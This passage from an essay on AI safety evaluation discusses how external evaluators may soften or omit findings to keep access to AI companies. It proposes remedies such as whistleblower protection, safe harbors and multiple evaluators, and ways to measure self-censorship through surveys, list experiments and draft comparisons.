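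Employees need protection as well. Since January 2026, a California law has barred the developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The law would probably not protect an engineer who told METR over lunch that her team was behind on its safety tests, yet embedded evaluation relies on conversations like that.

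If the law set the terms of access, a company could no longer withdraw access as punishment. Stanford HAI proposes a "safe harbor" for people who test released models, a promise not to suspend or sue those who act in good faith. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would address money more than access. Even a legal right of access has limits, because staff can answer slowly or volunteer nothing, as Meta's researchers reportedly did during the election studies. An evaluator might therefore still soften a report to keep staff helpful.

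The most promising remedy is probably to have several evaluators examine the same thing, because an evaluator who omits a finding that another will publish gains little and looks lenient. If three evaluators each have a 60 per cent chance of omitting the deleted logs, and they decide independently, the chance that all three omit them is only 22 per cent. It would be closer to 60 per cent if they all feared the same reaction from the same company. OpenAI, however, gave its four organisations different tasks, so they will have few chances to contradict one another, even if they are free to disagree in public.

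### How to detect self-censorship

Researchers could use an anonymous survey to ask evaluators whether they had avoided a topic, dropped a finding or softened a sentence because a company or donor might object. Specific questions work better than general ones. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024) measured self-censorship separately for each of ten disputed conclusions, and a survey in AI safety could do the same for topics such as criticism of a company's security or leaders. It should also cover actual punishment, so that readers can compare it with what people fear. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a survey of American university teachers in which between 4 and 11 per cent had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research.

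Anonymity is difficult when some teams have only a handful of people. A list experiment protects respondents better. Half of them see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "I have left out a finding because a company might object". Respondents report only how many statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, about 20 per cent of people have left out a finding, though nobody can tell who. However, the method needs a large sample. With 100 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error would be 28 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be zero. There may not be enough AI evaluators to reduce that margin much.

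Comparing drafts with published reports can reveal self-censorship without relying on people's memories. An evaluator could deposit its raw notes and first full draft with a university before the company sees anything. Years later, independent readers could count the findings that disappeared or became milder, without knowing which company each report was about. They could then check whether this happened more often with companies that the evaluator depended on. METR has disclosed the changes it made to its October review after Anthropic commented, but a comparison that starts with the draft sent to the company misses anything the evaluator removed earlier. Drafts also can't reveal studies that nobody dared to propose, so evaluators should record which ideas they rejected and why.

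Nobody seems to have published a survey or a comparison of drafts that measures self-censorship among AI safety researchers. A survey would be cheap, and a large funder such as Coefficient Giving could pay for one. Someone else would need to run it and keep the individual answers from Coefficient, because many respondents would depend on its grants and some questions should be about it.
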